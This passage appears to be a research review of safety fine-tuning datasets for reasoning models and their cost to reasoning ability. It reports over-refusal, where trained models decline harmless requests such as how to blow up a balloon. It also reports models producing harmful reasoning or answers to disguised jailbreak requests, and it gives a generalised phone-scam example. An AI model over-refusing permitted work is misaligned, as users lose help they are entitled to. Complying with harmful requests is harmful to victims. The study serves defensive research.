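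They repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models of the same size, using only GPQA to test reasoning. Each cell gives GPQA accuracy, then the harmful score.

| Training | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek32B | LIMO32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training only | 58.6 / 60.4 | 55.6 / 50.7 | 49.5 / 29.5 |
| Plus DirectRefusal | 35.4 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 34.9 / 1.2 |
| Plus SafeChain sample | 51.5 / 30.8 | 54.6 / 42.1 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

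Training on DirectRefusal lowered each model's reasoning score by about 15 points or more. The effects of SafeChain varied more between models. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point, which amounts to two questions, and became somewhat safer, while LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain traces, so they resembled its own. If that is right, developers should generate traces with the model they are training or a closely related one.

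### Why stopping at once could damage mathematics

Huang and colleagues did not test why the one-sentence trace hurts reasoning, but the likely reason is that the model learns to stop reasoning early and does so on harmless questions too. Over five passes through DirectRefusal, the model is trained 5,000 times on the same sentence followed by the end of the trace, with no long traces to counteract this.

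Even a small general tendency to stop would do a lot of damage over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, and the model has a probability $q$ of ending its trace too early at each one. It reaches the end with probability

$$(1-q)^{50}.$$

The model finishes 95% of the time if $q$ is 0.1%, but only 36% of the time if fine-tuning raises $q$ to 2%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a model could become much less accurate at mathematics without forgetting any mathematics.

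An experiment by Jiang and colleagues may explain why short traces make models so safe. They forced several of DeepSeek's R1 models to skip the trace and answer directly, without training them to do so. For the 7-billion-weight model, the share of safe responses on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. So these models could already refuse harmful requests, but the long trace made them less likely to. DirectRefusal may work partly by switching reasoning off, which would make the model both safer and less capable.

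The training may also have been too aggressive. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 5e-5, five times the rate used for STAR-1, and training this aggressively on 1,000 repetitive examples could damage a model in many ways. Comparing the length of the model's traces on mathematical problems before and after training would help to distinguish between the explanations.

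### How SafeChain and STAR-1 keep the reasoning in

Jiang and colleagues started SafeChain with 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of direct and disguised requests, half of them harmless. They had the R1 model with 70 billion weights answer each request five times. They kept a request only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified all five answers as safe, and they chose one of those answers at random. This left 40,000 examples, of which 22,112 are harmless requests.

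SafeChain's filtering rule produces clean data, but it also discards every request on which the 70-billion-parameter model sometimes fails. A smaller model would probably learn the most from those requests. Discarding them may be why SafeChain improves safety only moderately.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues paired the same requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that doesn't write long traces. The last two columns of the table give the share of safe responses. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench are programming tests.

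| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Plus SafeChain | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 | 61.2 |
| Plus GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| R1-8B | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Plus SafeChain | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
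| Plus GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 | 97.2 |

Training on the GPT-3.5 answers made the models very safe but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half, even though most of the requests were harmless. Harmless examples therefore don't preserve a model's reasoning ability if their answers contain no reasoning.

SafeChain did much less harm, and some scores rose, but the gains are doubtful because they may partly reflect starting scores that were too low. Wang and colleagues later tested the same untreated models and got 73.8% for R1-7B on HumanEval, compared with 39.0% in the SafeChain paper, and 33.3% for R1-8B on AIME, compared with 16.7%.

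Huang and colleagues present their results as contradicting the claim that SafeChain preserves reasoning. But their 1,000 training examples were all harmful requests, while over half of the full SafeChain set is harmless, so they tested a rather different treatment. DeepSeek32B, the closest of their models to those in the original experiment, also lost almost no reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues also trained on the full set, and found an average loss of 4.2 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.7 points for R1-7B. So training on the full set probably weakens reasoning slightly, by an amount that varies with the model.

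STAR-1 is a much smaller set, built by much harsher selection:

1. Wang and colleagues gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961.
2. They had GPT-4o sort the requests into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and wrote a policy for each category.
3. They gave each request and its policy to DeepSeek-R1, which wrote a trace that applies the policy, followed by an answer.
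4. They had GPT-4o score each result for safety, for using only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got 10 out of 10 on all three.
5. They removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

The training examples leave out the policy, so the model has to learn to recall it. The table gives average scores on four safety tests and five reasoning tests.

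| Model size (billions of weights) | Safe responses, before | After | Reasoning, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14 | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32 | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

On average, safety rose by 40 points and reasoning fell by 1.1, but some individual reasoning scores changed more. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.5 points on both GPQA and HumanEval, while the largest model gained 7.4 on HumanEval and lost 6.7 on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point drop amounts to two problems.

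STAR-1 and DirectRefusal both consist entirely of harmful requests, but training on STAR-1 harms reasoning far less. This difference and the damage from the GPT-3.5 answers suggest that realistic traces matter more than including harmless requests. The evidence is indirect because the experiments also differ in models and learning rates.

The traces also help safety. When Wang and colleagues deleted them from the training examples, the share of safe responses fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the smallest model and from 94.6% to 89.5% for the 8-billion-weight one. Ordinary chat models did slightly better without the traces. Wang and colleagues don't report reasoning scores for this comparison, which would have directly tested the explanation for the safety tax.

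The STAR-1 paper also attributes its advantage over SafeChain to its policy-based traces, because training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples gave better safety than training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples. But more than half of those SafeChain examples would have been harmless requests, so the model trained on them saw fewer than 500 harmful ones. The effect of selection is clearer, since a model trained on 1,000 STAR-1 examples with an average score of 7.7 scored about 12 points lower on safety than one trained on the top-scoring set.

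### Why models refuse harmless requests

Models trained on STAR-1 also refused too much. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming wording, two of them averaged 68.9%, where 100% means no over-refusal and a partial refusal counts as half. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, and added 915 of these, with full answers, to the training data. The average rose to 78.1% and reasoning improved by about a point, but the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

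Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace much of the problem to the refusal sentence. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests contained a refusal sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), a rationale explaining the danger, or both. Base models have only been pretrained, so earlier safety training couldn't affect the results.

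The table shows the share of requests each model complied with. Lower is better on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful requests, and higher is better on XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless ones.

| Model and training responses | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Llama, rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
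| Llama, both | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Mistral, refusal sentence only | 5% | 1% | 56% | 53% |
| Mistral, rationale only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral, both | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |

The Llama model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The one trained on rationales gave instructions for the balloon, but responded with a warning when asked about blowing up a house. Rationales that named the dangerous action worked better than a generic warning about "this kind of behavior". Compliance on XSTest was 80% for Llama and 83% for Mistral with the specific rationales, compared with 66% and 69% with the generic warning.

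Mistral was slightly less safe on MaliciousInstruct when trained only on rationales. It complied with six of the 100 requests, or eight when the rationales named the action, compared with none after training on both parts. On four harder tests, which include requests disguised to get past safety training, the rationale-only models were as safe as those trained on both parts.

Further experiments suggest that repetition is the main cause of the drop in compliance. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the Llama model's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase isn't a refusal, but it appeared only in responses to harmful requests, so the model could treat it as the start of a warning. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%. Moving the sentence to the end of the response raised it to 60%. A model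 that opens with "I'm sorry" is already set to refuse before it writes anything about the request, and a single alarming word may be enough to trigger that opening.

To test whether refusal becomes linked to single words, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to training requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. The effect sometimes spread to unrelated questions. Compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% when the refusal sentence was attached to "kill" or "steal", and only slightly further, to 36%, when it was attached to "money".

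The 1,024 ordinary examples did not prevent any of this, probably because few of them contained words like "shoot" or "kill". A model needs to see harmless requests that look dangerous so it can learn that such words alone don't make a request harmful. The 915 examples added to STAR-1 supplied these requests.

General ability was about the same in all three conditions. That is little evidence about the safety tax, since Kim and Kim didn't train reasoning models. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reasoning model keeps more of its ability when the refusal sentence is missing.

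Decoupled refusal training, a 2024 method, had already addressed a related weakness. Refusals in safety data come at the start of the response, so the data contains few examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. The method trains the model to break off and refuse at any point in a harmful response.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A refusal set divides requests into those the model should answer and those it should decline, but many requests fit neither group. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 handled two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model gave the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise, and flatly refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

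Yuan and colleagues work at OpenAI, which used their alternative, safe-completion training, for GPT-5. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operating detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response according to

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ is its safety and $h$ its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes offering a good alternative, so a refusal can earn a reward too. Suppose a user asks how fraudsters get people to read out bank codes. The scores below are invented.

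| Response | Safety $s$ | Helpfulness $h$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation, with advice on spotting such calls | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| The same, with a few of the caller's lines | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Complete script for the call | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The flat refusal scores low, and the complete script scores zero. But the third response scores slightly higher than the second, because multiplying the scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a mild violation. A developer can prevent this only by making $s$ fall steeply as soon as a response includes any operating detail.

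The request still matters to some extent under OpenAI's revised policy. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should refuse a user who says they intend to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left overall safety about the same on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Responses to malicious requests about crime and other illicit behaviour were slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor, as one would expect if the reward tolerates mild violations.

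Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal a 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives a 3. Ratings from human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy are better evidence. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

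GPT-5 also did better than o3, though the two differ in much more than safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI ran these evaluations of its own method. They measured only safety and helpfulness, so they don't show whether safe-completion training avoids the safety tax.

Some later work tries to make refusals more useful without giving them up. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the boundary between what the model answers and what it declines, but steers its responses to declined requests towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This may suit a developer who wants a firm rule about what the model will discuss. It would not help with the two pyrotechnics questions, where the model's boundary was in the wrong place.

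## Fuzzifying harmful reasoning traces

A refusal set normally gives the model new reasoning to copy. *AdvChain* (2025), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, describes the usual example as a harmful prompt, a trace that identifies the risk and justifies refusing, and a safe response. STAR-1 follows this pattern. FuSaR, which Chen and colleagues (not the Anthropic team) published in August 2025, instead keeps the harmful trace, makes it vague and adds a refusal after it. They claim it makes reasoning models both safer and better at reasoning. FuSaR did make their models much safer, but STAR-1 made the same models safer still, and the improvement in reasoning is doubtful.

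### A technique from anonymization

FuSaR is modelled on data anonymization, which often generalises details instead of deleting them. A hospital might replace a patient's age of 43 with "40 to 49" and their street with their region. Researchers can still use the generalised records to study how an illness varies with age. The hospital can also set a target for how general the records should be, such as k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its identifying values with at least $k-1$ others.

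Chen and colleagues treat a harmful trace similarly. The dangerous specifics correspond to the names and addresses, and the line of reasoning corresponds to the relation between age and illness. Their rules, which they summarize as "three keeps" and "two eliminations", preserve the logic of the trace while hiding its dangerous entities and procedures.

The comparison with anonymization is loose. The hospital knows which columns identify a patient, but the dangerous words in a trace aren't labeled, so the rewriter has to find them. Fuzzification also has no equivalent of $k$, so the developer has no numerical threshold for deciding when a trace is vague enough.

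### The telephone scam, step by step

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model how somebody could trick bank customers into approving a payment, and the model plans a phone call in its trace. This trace is procedural because it consists of steps to carry out. FuSaR changes three things in it.

| What changes | Original trace | Fuzzified trace |
|---|---|---|
| Entities become general terms | "The caller says he is from Northbank's fraud team." | "The person claims to represent an institution the target trusts." |
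| Numbers become words | "He reports a payment of £940, made 12 minutes ago." | "The person reports a recent and sizeable loss." |
| Chains of operations become shorter | "He asks for the code from the text message, enters it on a payment page and sends the money to another account." | "The person obtains a credential and misuses it." |

Changing entities and numbers preserves the structure of the trace, but shortening the chain removes intermediate steps. On the original trace, the model practises predicting what the caller does with the code and why he needs it. The fuzzified version replaces all of that with a single verb, so even an ideal fuzzified trace gives the model less practice in planning.

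An argumentative trace tries to justify a harmful opinion. Suppose the user wants a post saying that elderly victims of telephone fraud deserve their losses, and the model reasons:

> Pensioners are gullible. Anyone gullible enough to read out a code has agreed to lose the money. So nobody should feel sorry for them.

For this type of trace, FuSaR replaces the target with a general term and corrects false concepts. The result might be:

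> Some people are easier to deceive than others, but someone who reads out a code because they were lied to has not agreed to lose the money.

The old conclusion no longer follows, so the rewriter has to drop it or argue for a different one. The rewrite therefore preserves much less of the original reasoning than it would for a procedural trace. The corrected version is closer to the moral explanations in Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* than to an anonymized record.

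The last step appends the refusal to complete the training example, $R' + \text{Reject}(Q)$. For the scam, the model would train on the vague plan followed by a refusal to help deceive bank customers. Like most safety fine-tuning, this changes the model's behaviour but probably leaves the specifics in its weights.

### FuSaR beside refusals and safe traces

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,025 fuzzified examples. The distilled versions are smaller open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. For comparison, the researchers trained the same five models on DirectRefusal (one-sentence traces), STAR-1 (traces that apply a safety policy) and SafeChain (safe answers with their natural traces).

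The experiments measured safety with the harmful requests in AdvBench, both as originally worded and reworded to draw out more reasoning. They measured reasoning with the two sets of ARC science questions. The table gives the results for the largest model, with separate rates for its traces and responses.

| Training of the 32B model | Trace ASR, original | Trace ASR, reworded | Response ASR, original | Response ASR, reworded | Change on ARC-Easy | Change on ARC-Challenge |
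|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.65% | 65.00% | 11.35% | 32.50% | | |
| DirectRefusal | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.19% | −35.61 | −36.45 |
| STAR-1 | 0.38% | 5.00% | 0.00% | 0.38% | −0.17 | −1.34 |
| SafeChain | 44.23% | 67.88% | 7.88% | 35.00% | −0.17 | −1.00 |
| FuSaR | 19.42% | 37.69% | 0.19% | 14.81% | +0.88 | +0.67 |

FuSaR lowered all four attack success rates (ASR) considerably. On the reworded version of AdvBench, which has 520 requests, the number of harmful responses fell from 169 to 77 with FuSaR and to 2 with STAR-1. Chen and colleagues emphasise that FuSaR did better than SafeChain, which was not very difficult for the 32B model because SafeChain made it slightly less safe on three of the four measures.

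The FuSaR model still often produced harmful reasoning. On the original requests, it wrote 101 harmful traces but only one harmful response, so it nearly always refused in the end. On the reworded requests, it wrote 196 harmful traces and 77 harmful responses. If every harmful response followed a harmful trace, about 40% of those traces led to one. This is a risk of training a model to work through a plan and then refuse, because the model has already done most of the work by the time it has to refuse.

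Some of the trace ASR may come from how the judge treats vague text. FuSaR trains the model to describe harmful plans in general terms. A strict judge could count these descriptions as harmful even when the method worked as intended, while a judge that looks for usable instructions might not. The response ASR doesn't have this ambiguity, and STAR-1 did much better on that measure too.

ARC questions need little reasoning, so traces that end somewhat early should lower scores only slightly, yet DirectRefusal lowered the 32B model's score by 36 points. Chen and colleagues note that models trained on DirectRefusal often gave no response at all to harmful requests, and the 32B model probably did the same with many science questions. The smallest model's ARC scores hardly changed, but it still gave harmful responses to 52% of the original requests and 66% of the reworded ones. It apparently never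 picked up the habit of refusing, so its reasoning did not suffer.

### Is the comparison with STAR-1 unfair?

STAR-1 is far safer than FuSaR in these results and lowers the 32B model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about a point. The pattern is similar in most of the smaller models. The table gives the response ASR on reworded requests, then accuracy on ARC.

| Model | Untreated | STAR-1 | FuSaR |
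|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 68.46% / 60.20% | 4.81% / 57.86% | 20.77% / 84.28% |
| Qwen-7B | 56.15% / 83.28% | 2.31% / 83.61% | 17.50% / 85.28% |
| Llama-8B | 38.65% / 84.28% | 0.38% / 84.28% | 15.58% / 87.29% |
| Qwen-14B | 42.12% / 94.98% | 0.19% / 96.32% | 16.92% / 95.99% |
| Qwen-32B | 32.50% / 95.65% | 0.38% / 94.31% | 14.81% / 96.32% |

Chen and colleagues compare FuSaR's safety only with SafeChain's. They say a comparison with STAR-1 or DirectRefusal would be unfair because FuSaR's data contain no explicit refusal sentences. Those two datasets do contain such sentences, and models trained on them often output little besides refusals.

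This seems hard to reconcile with their formula, in which every training example ends with $\text{Reject}(Q)$. They may mean that FuSaR's responses decline in varied words instead of a stock phrase. That could matter, since Kim and Kim found that a repeated refusal sentence makes models refuse harmless requests. But while this is a reason to measure over-refusal, it doesn't justify leaving out the comparison. A developer choosing between two datasets wants to know how each affects the model, whatever sentences it contains.

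The objection would be sound if training on STAR-1 made models safer but also harmed them in a way that ARC can't detect. There is some sign of this, since models trained on STAR-1 also refused too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, so we don't know whether FuSaR does better. If models trained with FuSaR refused hardly any harmless requests, some developers might accept its higher attack success rate.

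*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* presents a stronger case against STAR-1. The paper tests whether models refuse when they have to piece together a harmful aim from fragments scattered through a long text. A 7-billion-parameter R1 model trained on STAR-1 was safe every time the text stated the aim directly, but 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to infer the aim. SafePath, another safety-trained version of the same model, gave unsafe responses 18% of the time when it had to infer the aim. The near-perfect AdvBench scores of models trained on STAR-1 therefore probably overstate how safe they are in general.

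FuSaR might do better on such a test because its traces give the model practice in working out what a plan amounts to. It might also do worse if the model completes the plan and then fails to refuse, as it did with many of the reworded requests. This experiment would test fuzzification much better than AdvBench, where a model can often succeed just by recognising an openly harmful request.

### How much reasoning ARC can vouch for

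The claim that FuSaR improves reasoning in the largest model rests partly on a very small gain of 0.67 points on ARC-Challenge. The reported percentages fit a set of 299 questions, so the model answered 286 correctly before FuSaR training and 288 after. With STAR-1, it answered 282 correctly. Compared with STAR-1, FuSaR therefore produced six more correct answers out of 299, but also 75 more harmful responses out of 520.

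All ten ARC changes for FuSaR are positive, which is harder to attribute to chance than any single gain. These results suggest that FuSaR did no visible damage to the models' performance on elementary science. But STAR-1 and SafeChain also scored within about 4 points of the untreated models in nearly every case, and both beat FuSaR on ARC-Easy with the 14B model. ARC therefore hardly distinguishes between methods that leave some reasoning in the trace.

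The one large loss outside DirectRefusal is a drop of 23.79 points on ARC-Easy for the 7B model trained on SafeChain. It looks like a mistake. The same model lost only 0.34 points on the harder questions, and most of the other ARC-Easy scores fit a set of 570 questions, while no whole number out of 570 gives this model's 67.79%. (A few other entries don't fit either, including FuSaR's own score for the 14B model.)

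Huang and colleagues found their safety tax on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science, which need much longer traces. Any benefit from preserving the line of reasoning should show up on these tasks. A fuzzified trace still demonstrates several connected steps, so one might expect FuSaR to do less damage than a set of short refusals. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Their claim of balance relies on questions that the 32B model could already answer almost perfectly, so their tests could detect a loss but very little improvement.

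### An odd gain in the smallest model

The result for the 1.5B model is quite different. After fine-tuning on 1,025 examples about harmful requests, its ARC-Easy score rose by 14 points and its ARC-Challenge score by 24, from 60.20% to 84.28%, which is slightly higher than the untreated 7B model's score. Chen and colleagues take the ARC results as evidence that FuSaR improves reasoning, but a change this large is a reason to check for a more ordinary explanation.

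One possibility is that the untreated model often failed to finish its trace or to state a clear choice, and that fine-tuning fixed this. Small reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of space. Suppose that the two versions know equally much, that each is right 84.28% of the time when it gives a readable answer, and that the fine-tuned version always gives one. Then the share of unreadable outputs from the untreated model would be

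$$1 - \frac{60.20}{84.28} \approx 29\%.$$

The same calculation for ARC-Easy gives 16%. A lower figure makes sense because easier questions need shorter traces, so the model would run out of space less often. Under this explanation, the model need not have gained any new reasoning ability.

STAR-1 and SafeChain also contain complete traces with clear endings, but the 1.5B model's ARC-Challenge score stayed near 60% after training on either of them. For this explanation to hold, FuSaR's traces would have to train the model to finish more effectively, perhaps because their reasoning is similar to that in an ARC answer.

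The improvement could also be real. A weak model may learn something about breaking problems into steps from a thousand traces, even on unrelated subjects. But then it is surprising that the 7B model gained only about 2 points, since it also had room to improve. A difference in test settings could also explain the result, for example if the FuSaR model had a longer output limit. Counting the unfinished outputs before and after training would largely settle which explanation is right.

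### What happens without the traces

Chen and colleagues also trained each model on the responses alone, without the fuzzified traces. The table gives the attack success rates on the reworded requests.

| Model | Trace ASR: untreated | Responses only | Full FuSaR | Response ASR: untreated | Responses only | Full FuSaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 84.04% | 73.08% | 51.15% | 68.46% | 60.38% | 20.77% |
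| Qwen-7B | 77.12% | 66.15% | 48.46% | 56.15% | 43.27% | 17.50% |
| Llama-8B | 67.69% | 20.00% | 40.77% | 38.65% | 13.27% | 15.58% |
| Qwen-14B | 66.92% | 67.88% | 36.92% | 42.12% | 41.35% | 16.92% |
| Qwen-32B | 65.00% | 66.92% | 37.69% | 32.50% | 47.88% | 14.81% |

The traces account for most of the improvement in the four Qwen models. They also account for most of the odd gain in the 1.5B model, which scored only 66.56% on ARC-Challenge when trained on the responses alone.

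Chen and colleagues describe the response-only models as safer than the untreated ones, but the 32B model's responses became less safe. Their attack success rate (ASR) rose from 32.50% to 47.88%, and from 11.35% to 17.31% on the original requests. Training on a thousand clear refusals is unlikely to make a model more willing to help with crimes. The responses may be milder than the name $\text{Reject}(Q)$ suggests, or fine-tuning without traces may have disturbed the model's earlier safety training.

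Llama-8B is the exception. Training on the responses alone lowered its trace ASR to 20.00%, about half the rate with full FuSaR, and gave it slightly safer responses on the reworded requests. On the original requests, the response-only version had safer traces (11.92% harmful, against 26.92% with full FuSaR) but less safe responses (4.04% harmful, against 0.58%).

Llama-8B may have learned to write very short traces or to skip them, which would leave the judge less text to mark as unsafe. Jiang and colleagues had found that R1 models become much safer when they answer without a trace. This would explain Llama-8B's result but not why the Qwen models behaved differently. Llama-8B's ARC scores stayed close to those with full FuSaR, so the fuzzified traces seem to have helped it little.

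The ablation also has a more basic limitation, which is that it shows that traces usually help, but not that making them vague helps. To test that, Chen and colleagues would have needed to train a model on the original harmful traces followed by the same responses. If that model were equally safe, the benefit would come from training on harmful reasoning that ends in a refusal, and fuzzification would matter only for keeping dangerous details out of the training data.

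### Filling in the blanks

Somebody may be able to identify a patient from anonymized medical records by combining the remaining fields with other information. A fuzzified trace has the same weakness, because a reader may be able to restore the missing details. This is easier when more of the possible details would work.

Suppose a trace for a dangerous recipe has five blurred terms, each with ten plausible readings, for a total of 100,000 combinations. If only ten of them produce the dangerous result, someone guessing at random needs about 10,000 attempts. Suppose the trace for the telephone scam has three blurred terms with five readings each, or 125 combinations. The trusted institution could be a bank, a tax office or a telephone company, and the credential could be a code or a password. If 100 of the 125 combinations make a workable scam, the first guess will usually work. These numbers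 are invented, but they show why the number of blurred terms is a poor measure of the remaining danger.

The reader of a fuzzified recipe can do better than guess the missing details at random, since they may know some chemistry or may ask another model. The fine-tuned model itself is an especially good source, because its weights probably still contain the details it has learned not to mention. A user who reads its vague trace could ask about one term at a time, in questions that each look harmless.

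Chen and colleagues didn't test whether anyone can reconstruct the details they blurred. A developer could test this by giving a capable model the fuzzified trace, asking for the missing specifics, and having an expert score the result. The developer would also need to ask the model for the same plan without the trace and have that answer scored. The difference between the two scores would show how much danger the fuzzified trace adds. The test matters most to anyone who wants to publish the traces or reuse them to train other models.

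### The revised version, and methods that resemble it

Chen and colleagues have since revised the paper under the title *RAJ-PGA*, and the revision moves away from fuzzification. Its abstract describes a method called Principle-Guided Alignment (PGA), which turns harmful traces into "safe, constructive, and educational responses". (RAJ is the attack they use to obtain the traces.) This is closer to rewriting, because the training data now presents the harmful subject together with an explanation of how to handle it, instead of a vague plan followed by a refusal.

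The dataset is also nearly four times as large, with 3,989 verified examples instead of 1,025. According to the abstract, defence success rates improve by up to 29.5% on several sets of attacks, and general reasoning stays the same or improves. It is difficult to tell whether this is progress on the first version, because the two versions report safety in different ways and on different tests. The 29.5% is a best case, and the best case in the first version was a fall of nearly 55 points in response ASR, for the 1.5B model on the original AdvBench requests. Since the treatment changed too, good results for PGA would not confirm that fuzzification works.

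No independent group seems to have replicated either version. The most similar method may be one from Pan, Tian and colleagues, who object that existing safety training tends to make models refuse harshly at any sign of risk. Their method removes the harmful entities and relations from a user's query and keeps the safe ones. Like FuSaR, it relies on separating dangerous specifics from the rest of a text. But it changes the question instead of the reasoning, so its results provide little evidence about whether vague traces make good training data.

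Other researchers pursue safer traces without abstraction. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models with up to 671 billion weights using verifiable rewards, and reports much safer traces than competing methods produce. But the paper mainly evaluates safety for the largest model, so it doesn't establish how the method affects reasoning ability at that size.

The most direct challenge to FuSaR is *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the structure of a model's reasoning causes its harmful answers, and that safety training should change that structure. Their method, AltTrain, does this with ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, and they report that the safety gains carry over to several kinds of task and to other languages. If they are right, FuSaR hides the dangerous words but preserves the reasoning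 structure that causes the harmful answers.

The head-to-head results fit this view fairly well. On reworded requests, the 32B model had a trace ASR of 5.00% after training on STAR-1, which replaces problem-solving with a check against a policy, and 37.69% after training on FuSaR, which keeps the problem-solving. But the two datasets differ in their requests and responses as well as their traces. To test whether the structure of the traces causes the difference, researchers would have to write both a fuzzified trace and a policy-based trace for each request, put the same refusal after both, and compare the resulting models on disguised attacks, harmless questions and long mathematical problems.

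## Writing safety reasoning that a model can learn without losing skill

Safety datasets for reasoning models usually contain traces that another model wrote. Huang and colleagues suspected that this adds to the safety tax. If so, a developer could reduce the tax by changing who writes the safety reasoning while keeping its content. Huang developed this idea with Xie and others in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie et al., 2026). The paper attributes the tax to distribution mismatch, which means that the training traces differ from what the student, the model in training, would have written itself.

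### What mismatch looks like in probabilities

Suppose the student must learn to recognise a request about bank codes as part of a scam. The table shows two ways to write that thought, with invented values for the probabilities the student would assign before training. It treats each word as one token.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own wording | Wait | this | sounds | like | a | scam |
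| Probability $p$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| $-\log p$ | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Another model's wording | This | request | constitutes | facilitation | of | fraud |
| Probability $p$ | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| $-\log p$ | 3.00 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.11 | 1.20 |

The total loss is about 3.8 for the student's own wording and 14.0 for the other model's. Training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to $1-p$, so the push is very small for "like" and close to its maximum for "facilitation". The words "constitutes" and "facilitation" make up 61% of the larger loss, although neither adds much information about the danger. Most of this training would therefore teach the student a formal style. The student uses the same weights for mathematics, so learning that style could disrupt how it writes out a solution.

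A trace has to surprise the student somewhat, because a student that already found the whole trace likely would learn almost nothing from it. Mismatch probably doesn't fully explain the safety tax. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence a thousand times. The student must soon find that sentence very likely, and further copies should then hardly change the weights. Yet DirectRefusal does more damage than datasets with long and varied traces.

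### Having the student rewrite its own lessons

Xie and colleagues call their method Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR). It takes an existing safety dataset and changes the wording:

1. Show the student an original trace and ask it to express the reasoning in its own words.
2. Do the same for the answer, in a separate prompt.
3. Reject a rewrite if it reaches 5,000 tokens without finishing, or if it contains phrases that suggest the model is commenting on its instructions instead of following them.
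4. Keep the original text wherever the rewrite fails.
5. Fine-tune the student on the result.

They tested DGR on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of Huang and colleagues' main model. The datasets were DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. In every trace of R1-ACT, an earlier dataset by In and colleagues, the model works out what the user wants, assesses the harm and then plans a response. The reasoning column gives the average score on four tests (GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro), and the safety column gives the average share of safe responses on three safety tests.

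| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
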